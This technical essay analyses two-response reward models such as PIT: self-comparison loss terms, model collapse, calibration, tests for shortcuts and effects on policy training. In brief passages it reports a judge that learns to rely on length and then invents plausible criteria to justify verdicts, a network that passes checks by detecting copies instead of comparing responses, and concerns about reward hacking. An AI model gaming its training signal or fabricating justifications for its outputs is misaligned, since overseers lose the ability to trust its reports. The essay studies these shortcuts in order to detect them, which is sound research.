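Every term in PIT's loss is a difference between two outputs, so adding the same number to all four outputs doesn't change the loss. The loss therefore does not determine c, the score a response gets when compared with itself. This score can differ between prompts because no term compares scores across prompts. It also need not be zero, and in PIT's own model it was negative.

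PIT's accuracy figures don't depend on c, because the test is whether R(a, b) is greater than R(b, a). But c can change the verdict if a developer saves a call by scoring only one order and using the sign to pick the winner. If c is 0.5 and A(a, b) is 0.3, then R(a, b) is 0.8 and R(b, a) is 0.2. Both are positive, so the developer would pick whichever response comes first.

Comparing a response with itself measures this bias directly. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, 50 pairs of identical responses and subtracted the rate at which each model preferred the second copy from the rate at which it preferred the first. The difference was at most 0.04. However, the models could call a tie, which may hide a slight preference, and none had been trained on PIT's loss. The test is simpler for a model that outputs a number, because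 R(a, a) is the bias. Subtracting R(b, b) from R(a, b) removes it but requires a second call to the model.

The constant also matters to anyone who compares scores across prompts, for example to keep only rewrites that beat their originals by a minimum amount. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied the same freedom in single-response reward models, where adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. They trained small models on human ratings from 0 to 4, with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the term was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%). But the 30% of responses it scored highest across all prompts had an average rating 0.118 points lower than the other model's top 30%. The free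 constant in R could do similar damage in PIT, but how much depends on how widely c varies between prompts, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

One remedy is to train the self-comparison towards zero. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a two-response model with two squared penalties. The first, R(a, a)², applies to a response compared with its own copy. The second, (R(a, b) + R(b, a))², applies to the two orders of a pair. These equal S(a, a)² and 4 S(a, b)², where S is the symmetric part of R, so together they push all of S towards zero, including its constant.

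The penalty on copies would rule out the collapse by itself if it were strong enough. A model with R(a, b) = f(a) has R(a, a) = f(a), so it can avoid the penalty only by scoring every response zero. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave the penalties weights of 0.1 or less, so a version of Model F that gives winners 1 and losers -1 would incur a penalty of at most 0.1 for its self-comparisons.

The two penalties together raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 70.8% to 71.5%, or about 36 more correct answers on a test set of 5,100 dialogues. That gain is close to what chance could produce, and it doesn't show which penalty helped. A large gain was unlikely because accuracy depends mostly on A, and the penalties act on S. PIT tried another way to fix the constant, regression towards set target scores, but found it less accurate.

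### Using both responses without comparing them closely

The self-comparison terms don't make the model do anything that a single-response reward model couldn't do with one subtraction. Let

R(a, b) = r(a) - r(b).

An R that scores each response separately and subtracts one score from the other is zero for every self-comparison, positive for w against l, and negative for l against w, so it satisfies every term. With clean labels, its loss goes to zero as the scores move further apart. The model has to read both responses, but it can score each one alone without checking, for instance, whether they disagree about a date and which one is right. PIT's loss therefore allows the network to learn the subtraction that the PIT paper rejected.

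Earlier work on ranking makes the same distinction between architectures. *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited* (2019) proves that applying a suitable output layer to the difference between two items' scores, f(x) - f(y), gives a consistent ranking, with no cycles and no preference between an item and itself. *Ranking Structured Objects with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) compares that design with a more general one that doesn't assign each item a single score. Both designs give no preference when an item is compared with itself, and both reverse their preference when the items are swapped, but only the general design can learn a cycle. A model can therefore handle self-comparisons perfectly whether or not it compares the two items jointly.

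*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem that describes what the subtraction leaves out. Any antisymmetric score splits in exactly one way into a difference f(a) - f(b) and a cyclic part that averages to zero over all opponents. Suppose that A(a, b) = 2, A(b, c) = 2 and A(a, c) = 1. Averaging each response's scores against all three, itself included, gives f(a) = 1, f(b) = 0 and f(c) = -1. The differences between these averages are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 2 for a over c. The remainder is a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 1.

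PIT's loss leaves A free to fit a cyclic part if the labels contain one, but nothing in the loss encourages one otherwise. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023) illustrates this dependence on the data with artificial preferences, generated from a difference of single scores plus an interaction between the two items, each with an adjustable strength. One model uses g(x) - g(x'), like a single-response reward model. The other uses f(x, x') - f(x', x), which is also the quantity inside the two-call loss. The second model stays accurate throughout. The first fails when the interaction is strong, and the gap between them narrows as the interaction weakens.

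Huang and colleagues built a reward model with an explicit cyclic part, which beat the baselines by 1.23 points on RewardBench 2 with one small base model. If that gain is typical of how much the interaction matters in real preferences, a network that learns only the subtraction loses little accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. It could lose more on pairs where the responses have to be checked against each other.

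There is also a cheaper way to satisfy the terms, which Wang and colleagues don't discuss. In every self-comparison, the second response repeats the first word for word. A network could learn to spot the repetition, output zero when it finds one, and otherwise ignore the second response:

R(a, b) = f(a) if a and b differ, and 0 if they are identical.

With f(w) = 1 and f(l) = -1, this model produces the same four outputs as Model D and has the same loss of 1.380. It reads the second response only to check whether it is a copy of the first. Attention makes copies easy to detect, so a transformer could plausibly learn to do this.

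A model can still ignore everything about the second response except whether it is a copy of the first. This trick fails if a response wins some comparisons and loses others. Suppose b beats c but loses to a. The pair with c requires f(b) to be above R(b, b), and the pair with a requires it to be below. If the dataset uses each response only once, this conflict never arises, and the five-term loss, like the one-call loss, doesn't rule out the trick. A model that ignores the second response completely still can't get its loss below 1.386, but a model that checks whether it is a copy can.

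Replacing the second copy of w with an equally good paraphrase would expose the copy detector. A model that judges quality should still give a score near c, while the copy detector's score will jump to f(w). Including paraphrases in the training loss would remove the trick, provided that they were of equal quality.

Judges that write out their reasoning can have a similar problem. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RightDiff* that a judge rewarded only for the right verdict learns to rely on length or formatting and then invents plausible criteria to justify its choice. They therefore have a larger model list the differences that matter in each training pair. If the judge picks the right response, it earns reward in proportion to how well its own list matches the larger model's; otherwise it earns none. PIT's loss constrains only four numbers per pair, which many different computations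 can produce, so it has no comparable check on how the model reached its score.

### What happens to the probabilities

A developer may want to know how likely annotators are to prefer a to b, as well as which response is better. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* notes that the one-call loss is lowest when the model outputs the true preference probability. The two-call loss has the same property if one reads the probability as sigmoid(2A), but loses it when the self-comparison terms are added.

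The reason is that the five terms favor different scales. Suppose that a beats b with probability p, and set d1 and d2 to zero, where the loss is lowest. Four of the terms become sp(-A) when a wins, and on their own they would make A equal to the log-odds of p. The remaining term is sp(-2A), which on its own would make A half the log-odds. To find the compromise, average the loss over both possible labels,

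p (4 sp(-A) + sp(-2A)) + (1 - p) (4 sp(A) + sp(2A)),

and set its slope to zero. Since sigmoid(-z) = 1 - sigmoid(z), this reduces to

2 sigmoid(A) + sigmoid(2A) = 3p.

At p = 0.75 the solution is A = 0.855, between the 1.099 that four of the terms favor and the 0.549 that the fifth does. Neither of the obvious ways to turn this A into a probability gives 0.75:

| True probability p | Best A, two-call loss | Best A, five-term loss | sigmoid(A), five-term | sigmoid(2A), five-term |
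|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.203 | 0.306 | 0.576 | 0.648 |
| 0.75 | 0.549 | 0.855 | 0.702 | 0.847 |
| 0.90 | 1.099 | 1.835 | 0.862 | 0.975 |

Subtracting the scores for the two orders and applying the sigmoid, as the two-call loss does, gives sigmoid(2A), which is overconfident. A result of 95% corresponds to a true probability of about 86%. Removing the constant from the score for a single order and applying the sigmoid gives sigmoid(A), which is underconfident.

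The correct way to convert A into a probability is p = (2 sigmoid(A) + sigmoid(2A))/3. For losses that depend on the prediction only through its agreement with the label, Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, give the formula that converts predictions into probabilities and show that any other conversion is inconsistent. Applying their formula to the loss 4 sp(-A) + sp(-2A) gives the same expression.

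The distortion doesn't change which response wins, because A is positive exactly when p is above one half and rises with p. It matters when the size of the score is used, such as to discard pairs on which the model's confidence is below 95%. It also stretches the rewards unevenly, making the best A about 1.5 times as large as under the two-call loss when p is near one half and about 1.7 times as large at p = 0.9.

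Because of this uneven stretching, the subtraction r(a) - r(b) is not quite optimal when labels are noisy, even if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose that a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 75% of the time. The odds multiply, so a beats c 90% of the time. The best value of A is 0.855 for each of the first two pairs and 1.835 for a against c. If each response had a single score, the value for a against c would have to be the sum of the other two, 1.710. The network could in principle lower its loss by departing from the subtraction, but by only about 0.001 per pair, while the loss on the pairs with 75% agreement is nearly 3. That reduction is far too small to train a network to compare responses jointly.

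## What the experiments with self-comparison terms showed

Wang and colleagues reported how often the reward model they trained with the five-term loss agrees with the labels, and how its scores are distributed on one dataset. The agreement figures can't show whether the added terms prevented the collapse, though the score distribution comes closer to showing this.

### Agreement with the labels

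Wang and colleagues compared their two-response model with an ordinary single-response reward model. Both started from PaLM 2 Bison, a mid-sized Google language model, and both trained on one third of each dataset, because the other two thirds went to supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models ran slowly, so the test used only 128 preference pairs per dataset. The percentages are easier to judge as counts:

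| Dataset | Two-response model | Single-response model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful conversations) | 65.63% (84 pairs) | 65.63% (84 pairs) | 0 pairs |
| OpenAI summaries | 72.66% (93 pairs) | 68.75% (88 pairs) | 5 pairs |
| Synthetic instructions | 96.09% (123 pairs) | 87.50% (112 pairs) | 11 pairs |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two-response model is generally better, but only the synthetic result supports this well. If both models judged the same 128 pairs, only the pairs that exactly one model got right help show which is better. The paper doesn't report how many of these there were, but the totals limit how many there could be.

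On the summaries, the most favorable case for the two-response model is that the models disagreed on five pairs and it was right on all of them. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. If the models disagreed on 15 pairs, split 10 to 5, the figure would be 30%. On the synthetic data, the two-response model made only five errors, so the single-response model was right alone at most five times. The least favorable split is therefore 16 to 5, and two equally good models would produce one at least that lopsided about 3% of the time. The tie on HH-RLHF is not strong evidence that the models are equally good. If they disagreed on 20 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy gap would be 3.5 percentage points.

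Wang and colleagues kept the version of each reward model that scored highest on 128 held-out pairs, and it is unclear from the paper whether these are the same pairs as in the table. If they are, the selection inflated both models' accuracy, possibly by different amounts.

The main problem is that a collapsed model with the same antisymmetric part A would have produced the same figures, and a larger test set would not change that. The synthetic result is still indirect evidence against a collapse, because the model did better than a single-response model, and a model that ignores the second response should do about as well as one. Perhaps it is easier to notice that a response fails a format requirement when the other response meets it. But the two models were also trained with different losses, and the paper gives only one accuracy per model and dataset, so some of the gap could come from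 the loss or from luck in training.

### The distribution of scores

Wang and colleagues plotted the four scores for the synthetic data and found the intended order, with both self-comparisons between the win and the loss. A collapsed model would have produced only two clusters, because each self-comparison would have coincided with a win or a loss. This is the best published evidence that the five-term loss function works as intended.

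The plot covers only one dataset, chosen because the reward models were most accurate there and the pattern was easiest to see. Its synthetic labels are also unusually clean, and the self-comparison terms apply the most pressure when labels are clean. On HH-RLHF, even GPT-4 agreed with only 71% of the labels, so the pressure was probably much weaker, and there is no plot for that dataset. The plot also doesn't rule out the copy detector from the previous section, because its self-comparisons would fall in the middle too.

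The scores for identical responses were negative because they equal the free constant c, which training happened to leave below zero. The same constant is part of every candidate's score, so it doesn't single out copies. Wang and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a penalty for repeating the old response, or for writing one that is only as good, but nothing in the loss would produce such a penalty.

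### Regression to fixed scores

Wang and colleagues also trained the model towards fixed targets of 1 for R(w, l), 0.5 for the two self-comparisons and 0 for R(l, w). Accuracy on 500 examples was about 5% lower than with the five-term loss. If that means percentage points, the gap is about 25 examples, which is less likely to be due to chance than the five-example gap on the summaries.

In theory, the targets have some attractive properties. Regression penalises the collapse too. If training minimises squared error, a model that ignores the second response can do no better than output 0.75 for the chosen response and 0.25 for the rejected one, for a total error of 0.25 per pair, while a model that reads both can reach zero. Regression also sets c to 0.5. With noisy labels, the best value of R(a, b) is the probability that annotators prefer a, whereas the five-term loss needs a conversion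 formula.

The drawback is that every pair has the same target gap, whether the chosen response is far better or barely better. The five-term loss requires only the right order and does not fix the size of the gap. This difference could explain the lower accuracy, but confirming that would require an experiment with fixed targets of different sizes.

### What is missing

A direct test of the self-comparison terms would train the same model with and without them and compare the results. Wang and colleagues give no figures for the model that collapsed, and they don't remove the added terms one at a time. The two terms that change only the opponent should be enough to prevent the collapse they saw, but without the other two, the loss would permit a model that scores only the opponent. They also don't measure how much the score depends on the second response. Their policy did learn to improve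 on the responses it was given, but a policy can do that even when its reward ignores those responses.

No one appears to have published a replication of this work or used the five-term loss since. The loss that Nie and colleagues give for Meta's two-response model contains no self-comparison. The most similar approach is the squared penalty on R(a, a) that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used in 2024, but they did not measure its effect separately.

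Other researchers have trained on ties between different responses. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds tied pairs to DPO, a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With ordinary DPO, this made the policy worse at translation and summarisation. Replacing the Bradley-Terry model with one that assigns a probability to ties prevented this decline and made the policy better at telling ties from clear preferences. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if annotators choose at random because they can't declare a tie, the reward model learns the wrong strength of preference.

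These papers don't test PIT's self-comparison terms, because their reward models score one response at a time. For such a model, r(a) - r(a) is always zero, so it learns nothing from comparing a response with itself. Tied pairs of different responses would still be useful for training a model that compares two responses, because it couldn't recognise those ties just by checking whether the responses are identical.

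### Three tests for the collapse

A developer who has a two-response model can check for the collapse without retraining it. The cheapest test uses the four scores that PIT's training already computes for each preference pair:

(R(w, w) - R(l, l)) / (R(w, l) - R(l, w)).

The numerator is zero if a response's score against a copy of itself doesn't depend on the response's quality. Dividing by the usual margin removes the scale, and the constant c cancels. The ratio is 0 for Model D, 1 for Model F and -1 for a model that scores only the opponent. For the blends t f(a) - (1 - t) f(b), it is 2t - 1. The model that output 5, 2, -2 and -5 in the previous section has a ratio of 0.4, so the test detects an error that barely affected the loss. Because some pairs have margins near zero, averaging the numerator and the denominator over many pairs before dividing is safer.

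A copy detector passes this test. Catching it requires at least three responses, so that the opponent can change without being a copy. All of them should answer the same prompt, because an irrelevant text might change the score merely by being unusual. The check first holds a fixed, replaces b with a worse response, and measures whether R(a, b) rises. It then holds b fixed and replaces a. If the two replacements change the score by similar amounts, the model relies on both responses about equally. This is a partial-input test, like removing the image from a multimodal model's input.

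The remaining test estimates how much the symmetric part S varies across all pairs of K responses to a prompt. S and A are computed for each pair by running the model on both orders. S is the same for every pair if the model makes a real comparison, but in a collapsed model the variance of S is (K - 2)/K times the mean square of A, or 0.8 times with ten responses. With two responses there is a single value of S, so the test is impossible. Developers who already compare all pairs in both orders have the data for this test.

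Here are the results to expect, with ten responses per prompt for the last column:

| Model | Ratio from self-comparisons | Share of score changes due to the second response | Variance of S / mean square of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of two scores | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Ignores the second response | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |
| Scores only the second response | -1 | 100% | 0.8 |
| Copy detector | 0 | 0% | 0.8 |

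A model that passes all three tests may still be scoring each response separately and subtracting one score from the other. To look for a joint comparison, a developer would have to check whether A(a, b) + A(b, c) differs from A(a, c) by more than noise.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) already includes suitable test data in a subset called Ties, which has 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and if the margin between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. The model with the best overall average scored 81.2 on Ties, while others in the top 21 ranged from 67.2 to 90.6. Training data made a large difference. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 and 56.0 with two different preference datasets and 87.6 with both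 combined.

The benchmark's scoring assumes one number per answer, so it can't detect a collapse, but it would be easy to adapt. A two-response model should give "red" a higher score against "brown" than against "green", and its score for "red" against "green" should be close to its score for "red" against itself. A collapsed model would give "red" the same score whichever answer it was compared with.

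### How language-model judges handle identical and equal responses

Studies of prompted judges, which are language models that developers ask for a verdict, come closest to running such tests. They show that handling copies correctly is much easier than handling responses of equal quality. They don't show how often reward models collapse, because the judges were never trained on the two-call loss.

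Soumik's test with identical responses found almost no preference for either position. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They use "dark current" to mean a preference between exact duplicates. They gave four judges two copies of the same answer to each of 102 prompts, 17 from each of the six subsets of RewardBench 2, under a neutral and a strict instruction. Seven of the eight combinations of judge and instruction produced no false preferences, and the eighth, gpt-oss-120b with the neutral instruction, produced two. Another judge made no errors on 485 further prompts. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts but picked a winner on all 80 pairs of blank ones.

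The same small Llama model did badly when the texts differed. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, and the model picked a winner every time. In 58 pairs it chose the same position in both orders, so its preference had almost nothing to do with the answers. Qwen2.5-14B also picked a winner nearly every time, choosing the same position in 32 pairs and the same answer in 27. Choosing by position can't be reasonable, but some of those 27 choices may be, since two answers can meet the same requirements and still differ in quality.

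A stricter instruction eliminated the false preferences of the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which had picked a winner in 26% of calls. But it also reduced how often the model detected that one answer met an additional requirement, from 94% to 50%. A judge can pass any test of ties by calling everything a tie, and a reward model that outputs a constant would pass a test that checked only R(a, a). Such tests also need to include responses that really differ.

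Judges can recognise that two different texts are equal when the criterion is precise. Usami and colleagues gave three models 96 pairs of short programs that were written differently but gave the same output on every allowed input. All three models called every pair a tie, whichever program came first and under both instructions. This kind of equality is far easier to define than equality between two helpful answers.

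On ordinary text, judges seldom declare ties even when allowed to. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons a tie and had trouble identifying the ones that people had called ties. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 declared a tie in 0.3% of calls, but 22.8% of matches ended in a tie because Phi-4 gave conflicting verdicts in the two orders. If R(a, b) is the judge's log-odds for the first response, with symmetric part S and antisymmetric part A, then whichever response is shown first wins in both orders when S > |A|, and whichever is shown second wins in both when S < −|A|. So in more than a fifth of these matches, the symmetric part was large enough to decide the verdict.

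This should happen mostly when A is small, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that pattern in essay grading. All six of its judges were less consistent on pairs of essays with equal human scores than on pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Gemma-3-12B's consistency was 0.78 on the equal-score pairs and 0.95 on the others, while the smaller Gemma-3-4B's was 0.19 and 0.53. The paper adds that essays with equal scores on a coarse scale may still differ in quality.

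That caution also applies to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), which asked two OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each. When the models scored the answers separately, the average gap was at most 0.36 points out of 10. When the models compared the answers directly, 13.6% of verdicts on average went against the majority for that pair, so most pairs had a fairly stable winner. Yagubyan suggests that a forced choice can turn a weak or nonexistent difference into a verdict. However, the separate scores averaged above 9, which left little room to show a difference.

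*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) supports the other reading. GPT-5 could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same prompt tied about 67% of the time. Asking it to compare answers directly improved its choices substantially, so many of the tied answers differed in quality. A developer who wants to test R on equally good responses therefore can't rely on tied scores alone, and needs answers known in advance to be equally good, as with the colors of the rainbow or the equivalent programs.

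## What the collapse changes when a policy is trained

PIT trains a policy to rewrite an existing response b as y. The reward is R(y, b) minus the usual penalty, weighted by beta, for drifting from the starting model. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the collapse barely harms this kind of training, even though a collapsed reward model ignores b and the reward is supposed to measure improvement over b.

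### Why the existing response cancels

The best policy under such a penalty has a known form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives for any reward:

π*(y | b) = π0(y | b) exp(R(y, b)/beta) / Z(b).

Here π0 is the starting model, and Z(b) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding to R any term h(b) that depends only on the prompt and the existing response multiplies Z(b) and the numerator for every y by exp(h(b)/beta), so the policy stays the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* states this as a lemma about rewards that differ by a function of the prompt, and for PIT's policy the existing response is part of the prompt.

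With Bradley-Terry preferences, Model D gives a reward of (f(y) - f(b))/2 and Model F gives f(y). The f(b) cancels, which leaves exp(f(y)/(2 beta)) for Model D and exp(f(y)/beta) for Model F. The two reward models lead to the same family of policies, and Model F with a beta of 2 gives exactly the policy that Model D gives with a beta of 1. In the running example, f(w) = 2 and f(l) = 0. If beta is 1 and the starting model writes w and l equally often, the results are:

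| Reward model | R(y, b) | Factor on the odds of w over l | Share of w afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | (f(y) - f(b))/2 | e^1, or 2.7 | 73% |
| Model F | f(y) | e^2, or 7.4 | 88% |
| Scores only the second response | -f(b) | 1 | 50% |

Developers tune beta anyway, so they can easily compensate for a factor of two. Wang and colleagues grouped their policy checkpoints by divergence from the starting model, took the one or two with the highest reward from each group, and read 10 to 20 outputs before choosing. That procedure would have hidden most of the difference. GRPO is one of the algorithms that reinforce responses scoring above their group's average. Its original form also divides each score's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation. If the whole group shares one existing response, the division removes the factor of two, and Models D and F produce identical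 updates.

The last row of the table shows the serious failure, a model that scores only the existing response. It gives every y the same reward, so the policy learns nothing. PIT's five-term loss penalizes this model and Model F equally, even though Model F is nearly harmless in policy training.

This also changes which of PIT's terms matter. For a given opponent b, the policy's training depends only on how R ranks new responses against b. The two self-comparison terms with a fixed opponent train R to make this ranking. The other two terms counter the collapse Wang and colleagues saw, but they compare scores against different opponents, and such comparisons never affect which policy is best.

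The terms with a fixed opponent are useful because most of the symmetric parts that the two-call loss allows are worse than Model F's. Suppose Model D adds 0.01 for every word in the two responses combined, a bonus that doesn't change the two-call loss. If l is 200 words longer than w, l now earns 1 more than w against any existing response, and training makes the worse response more likely. Model F's symmetric part, (f(y) + f(b))/2, avoids this problem only because it happens to rise with quality.

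A real comparison may still make training smoother. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that leaving out a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the optimum but can make the policy gradient noisy. It adds that earlier developers subtracted the reward of a human-written response to reduce this noise. Model D subtracts f(b) in the same way. With Model F, the noise has to be reduced by the value network, a second network that predicts the expected reward in algorithms such as PPO.

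### Where the second response does matter

The cancellation depends on the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out cyclic preferences. Suppose instead that *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each by a score of 1, and that a PIT policy starts with equal probabilities for all three. With a beta of 1, a policy that receives *b* should write *a* 67% of the time, *b* 24% and *c* 9%. If it receives *c*, it should mostly write *b*. A collapsed model gives all three responses the same score, so the policy stays at one third each.

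Only a policy that receives the existing response can exploit a cycle like this. An ordinary policy receives just the prompt, and the closed form in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that its optimum depends on the reward averaged over opponents. If a, b and c are equally common opponents, each response's average is zero, so training with even a perfect two-response model gives the policy no preference among them.

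Cancellation also fails when the reward is the probability of winning instead of the raw score. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe standard RLHF as maximising the log-odds of beating some opponent, and under Bradley-Terry the opponent drops out because the log-odds are a difference of two scores. The probability itself is sigmoid(r(y) - r(b)), which doesn't split that way. Take two candidate responses with scores of 2 and 0:

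| Score of the existing response | Gap in raw reward | Gap in win probability | Factor on the odds at beta = 0.1, using win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 2 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.46 | 102 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.04 | 1.5 |

A collapsed model that outputs sigmoid(r(y)) has a gap of 0.38 in every row. Xu and colleagues train on win probability partly because it flattens once a response clearly beats its reference, so further improvement adds little reward. They expect this to discourage reward hacking. A collapsed model's reward would still flatten, but at a fixed level of quality regardless of the reference.

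Xu and colleagues run the model on both orders of the two responses and average the two estimates of the win probability, which guarantees exactly 0.5 when the responses are identical. This guarantee does not prevent the collapse, because a collapsed model's average, (sigmoid(f(y)) + 1 - sigmoid(f(b)))/2, is also 0.5 when y and b are the same.

A rule that depends on the sign of R fails sooner. Suppose a developer keeps revising a response as long as R(new, old) is positive, and successive versions score 2, 2.6 and 2.4. Model D outputs 0.3 for the first revision and -0.1 for the second, so the developer stops and keeps the first revision. Model F outputs 2.6 and 2.4, both positive, so the developer accepts the worse second revision and continues. Subtracting R(old, new) from R(new, old) fixes this because it leaves only the antisymmetric part, which compares the two responses even in Model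 F.

PIT needed a good rule for when to stop revising. Wang and colleagues revised 1,000 responses from each of two datasets five times and rated all the versions with Elo scores, the rating system from chess. On the summaries, the rating rose from 900 for the originals to 1022 and 1049, then fell to 1031, 985 and 1013. On the HH-RLHF conversations, it rose from 921 to 1033, then varied between 1016 and 1036 with no clear trend. The order among the revisions sometimes changed when they shuffled the comparisons, so only the rise from the original to the first revision is certain. They suggest stopping when a revision brings little gain, but they did not try using R to measure that gain.

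Some training algorithms use the sign too. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy for creative writing by picking one response from each group as a temporary reference. Every response that beats it gets +1 and the rest get -1. The update uses these numbers without subtracting the group's average, on the expectation that wins and losses will balance out. If the judge ignored the reference, a group of uniformly good responses could all get +1, and the update would contain noise but no information about which response was best.

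If the two-response model's higher accuracy on PIT's synthetic data comes from reading both responses, the collapse also removes that advantage, and the policy trains on more wrong rewards.

### When the opponents come from the same policy

The cancellation assumes that the policy can't influence b. But many developers compare the policy's own samples with each other, so each response is also an opponent for the rest of its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case using the same split into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. With K responses per prompt, GRPO (without the division by the standard deviation) gives the antisymmetric part a weight of K/(K-1) and the symmetric part a weight of (K-2)/(K-1).

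Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the collapse is again harmless. With these weights, Model D's updates point in the same direction as Model F's. They are equally large when K is 2 and 53% as large when K is 16. The symmetric part vanishes with two samples per prompt, so the word-count bonus described above would have no effect, but with 16 samples the bonus would enter at 93% of its weight.

Gao and colleagues propose a different algorithm, Team-GRPO, which credits each response with its effect on the group's total reward. This suits their problem of rewarding a group for being diverse, but it doesn't suit a reward model that compares two responses. In a real comparison, whatever one response gains the other loses, so the total is always zero and the policy would learn nothing from Model D. Model F's total does rise with quality, so the policy could learn from the collapsed model but not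 from the correct one. Gao and colleagues also give an estimator for designers who want to credit each response only for its own reward against fixed opponents, and this estimator suits comparisons much better.

### Does PIT penalise copying?

The formula for the best policy confirms that the negative constant c in PIT's scores can't penalize copying, contrary to what Wang and colleagues thought. If c is -0.5, every possible y scores 0.5 lower than it would with c = 0, Z(b) cancels the change, and copying is just as likely. Copying does become rarer in training, but only because better responses score higher, so a rewrite that is only as good as the original doesn't become more likely relative to a copy.

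If the penalty instead applies only to copies, so that R drops by k only when y equals b, the odds of copying fall by a factor of e^(k/beta). With k and beta both 1, a policy that would have copied 10% of the time copies about 4% of the time. If beta is 0.1, it almost never copies. The paraphrase test for copy detectors would also distinguish these two cases, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

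The copy detector gives 0 to any copy and f(y) to everything else, so it would change how often the policy copies, sometimes in an unwanted direction. Copying a good existing response, with f(b) = 1, earns 1 less than writing an equally good paraphrase, but copying a bad one, with f(b) = -1, earns 1 more than writing an equally bad paraphrase.

PIT's policy sometimes copied the response it was given to improve. Wang and colleagues noticed this at low sampling temperatures and suggested using it as a signal to stop revising. In one of their examples, about how many terms a mayor can serve, the second revision is identical to the first, and the third, fourth and fifth are identical to each other. This copying isn't strong evidence about the reward, because PIT's training never used the policy's own revisions as the existing response, but it gives little reason to think the reward penalized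 repetition effectively.

### PIT's policy results in 2023

Wang and colleagues trained the policy in two stages. In the first, the existing responses were the dataset's chosen and rejected responses. In the second, they came from a separate model already trained with ordinary RLHF, which PIT was meant to improve on. The main baseline was Self-Refine, which prompts a language model to criticise its own response and then rewrite it.

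The evaluation used GPT-4 on 128 examples, an independent single-response reward model called DeBERTa on 1,000, and people on 170. The figures are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

| Comparison | GPT-4 | DeBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT against original responses, HH-RLHF | +28.1 | +14.0 | |
| PIT against original responses, summaries | +20.3 | +7.2 | |
| PIT against original responses, synthetic data | +33.6 | | |
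| Self-Refine against original responses, HH-RLHF | +43.8 | +8.9 | |
| PIT against Self-Refine, HH-RLHF | -3.9 | +3.7 | +23.5 |
| PIT against Self-Refine, synthetic data | +10.2 | | |

The human result corresponds to 80 wins, 40 losses and 50 ties, which is too lopsided to be chance. Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-4's different result to its bias toward long, detailed answers, which Self-Refine tends to produce.

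PIT's policy improved responses, but this doesn't show that the self-comparison terms helped, because by the cancellation argument a collapsed reward model could have trained much the same policy. Part of the policy's skill also came from fine-tuning before any reinforcement learning, when Wang and colleagues trained it to write the chosen response given the rejected one. They already had an ordinary single-response reward model trained on the same data. Training a second PIT policy with that model would have directly tested whether comparing responses was worth the trouble, but they don't report trying this.

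They tested the two stages separately and together on HH-RLHF, with DeBERTa as the evaluator. The policy's margin over the original responses was 4.4 points with only the first stage, 0.2 with only the second, and 14.0 with both. According to them, the second stage produced little gain on its own because the RLHF model's responses were already much better than the dataset's, so a policy that started with them rarely found an improvement to learn from.

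This result also shows that training may not reach the policy given by the closed form. The second stage uses the same reward, penalty and starting model whether or not the first stage came before it, so the best possible policy is the same in both cases. The trained policies were far apart, so at least one stopped well short of the optimum. Zhang and Ranganath similarly found in their experiments that how well the optimisation succeeded predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. Two reward models with the same optimum can therefore produce different policies, for example because one gives larger or noisier rewards.

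### Policy training with comparisons since 2025

More recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether comparing responses produces a better policy. Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO and with their pairwise version. The pairwise version scored 52.3 overall on their internal tests, against 50.9 for ordinary PPO. Its average gain across eight public benchmarks was about one point. It scored 4.0 points higher on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, and 3.0 higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 1.5 lower on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. The gain can't be credited to the comparison alone, because the pairwise version also differs from ordinary PPO in its reward model, its use of win probability and its value network, which takes the reference answer as an additional input.

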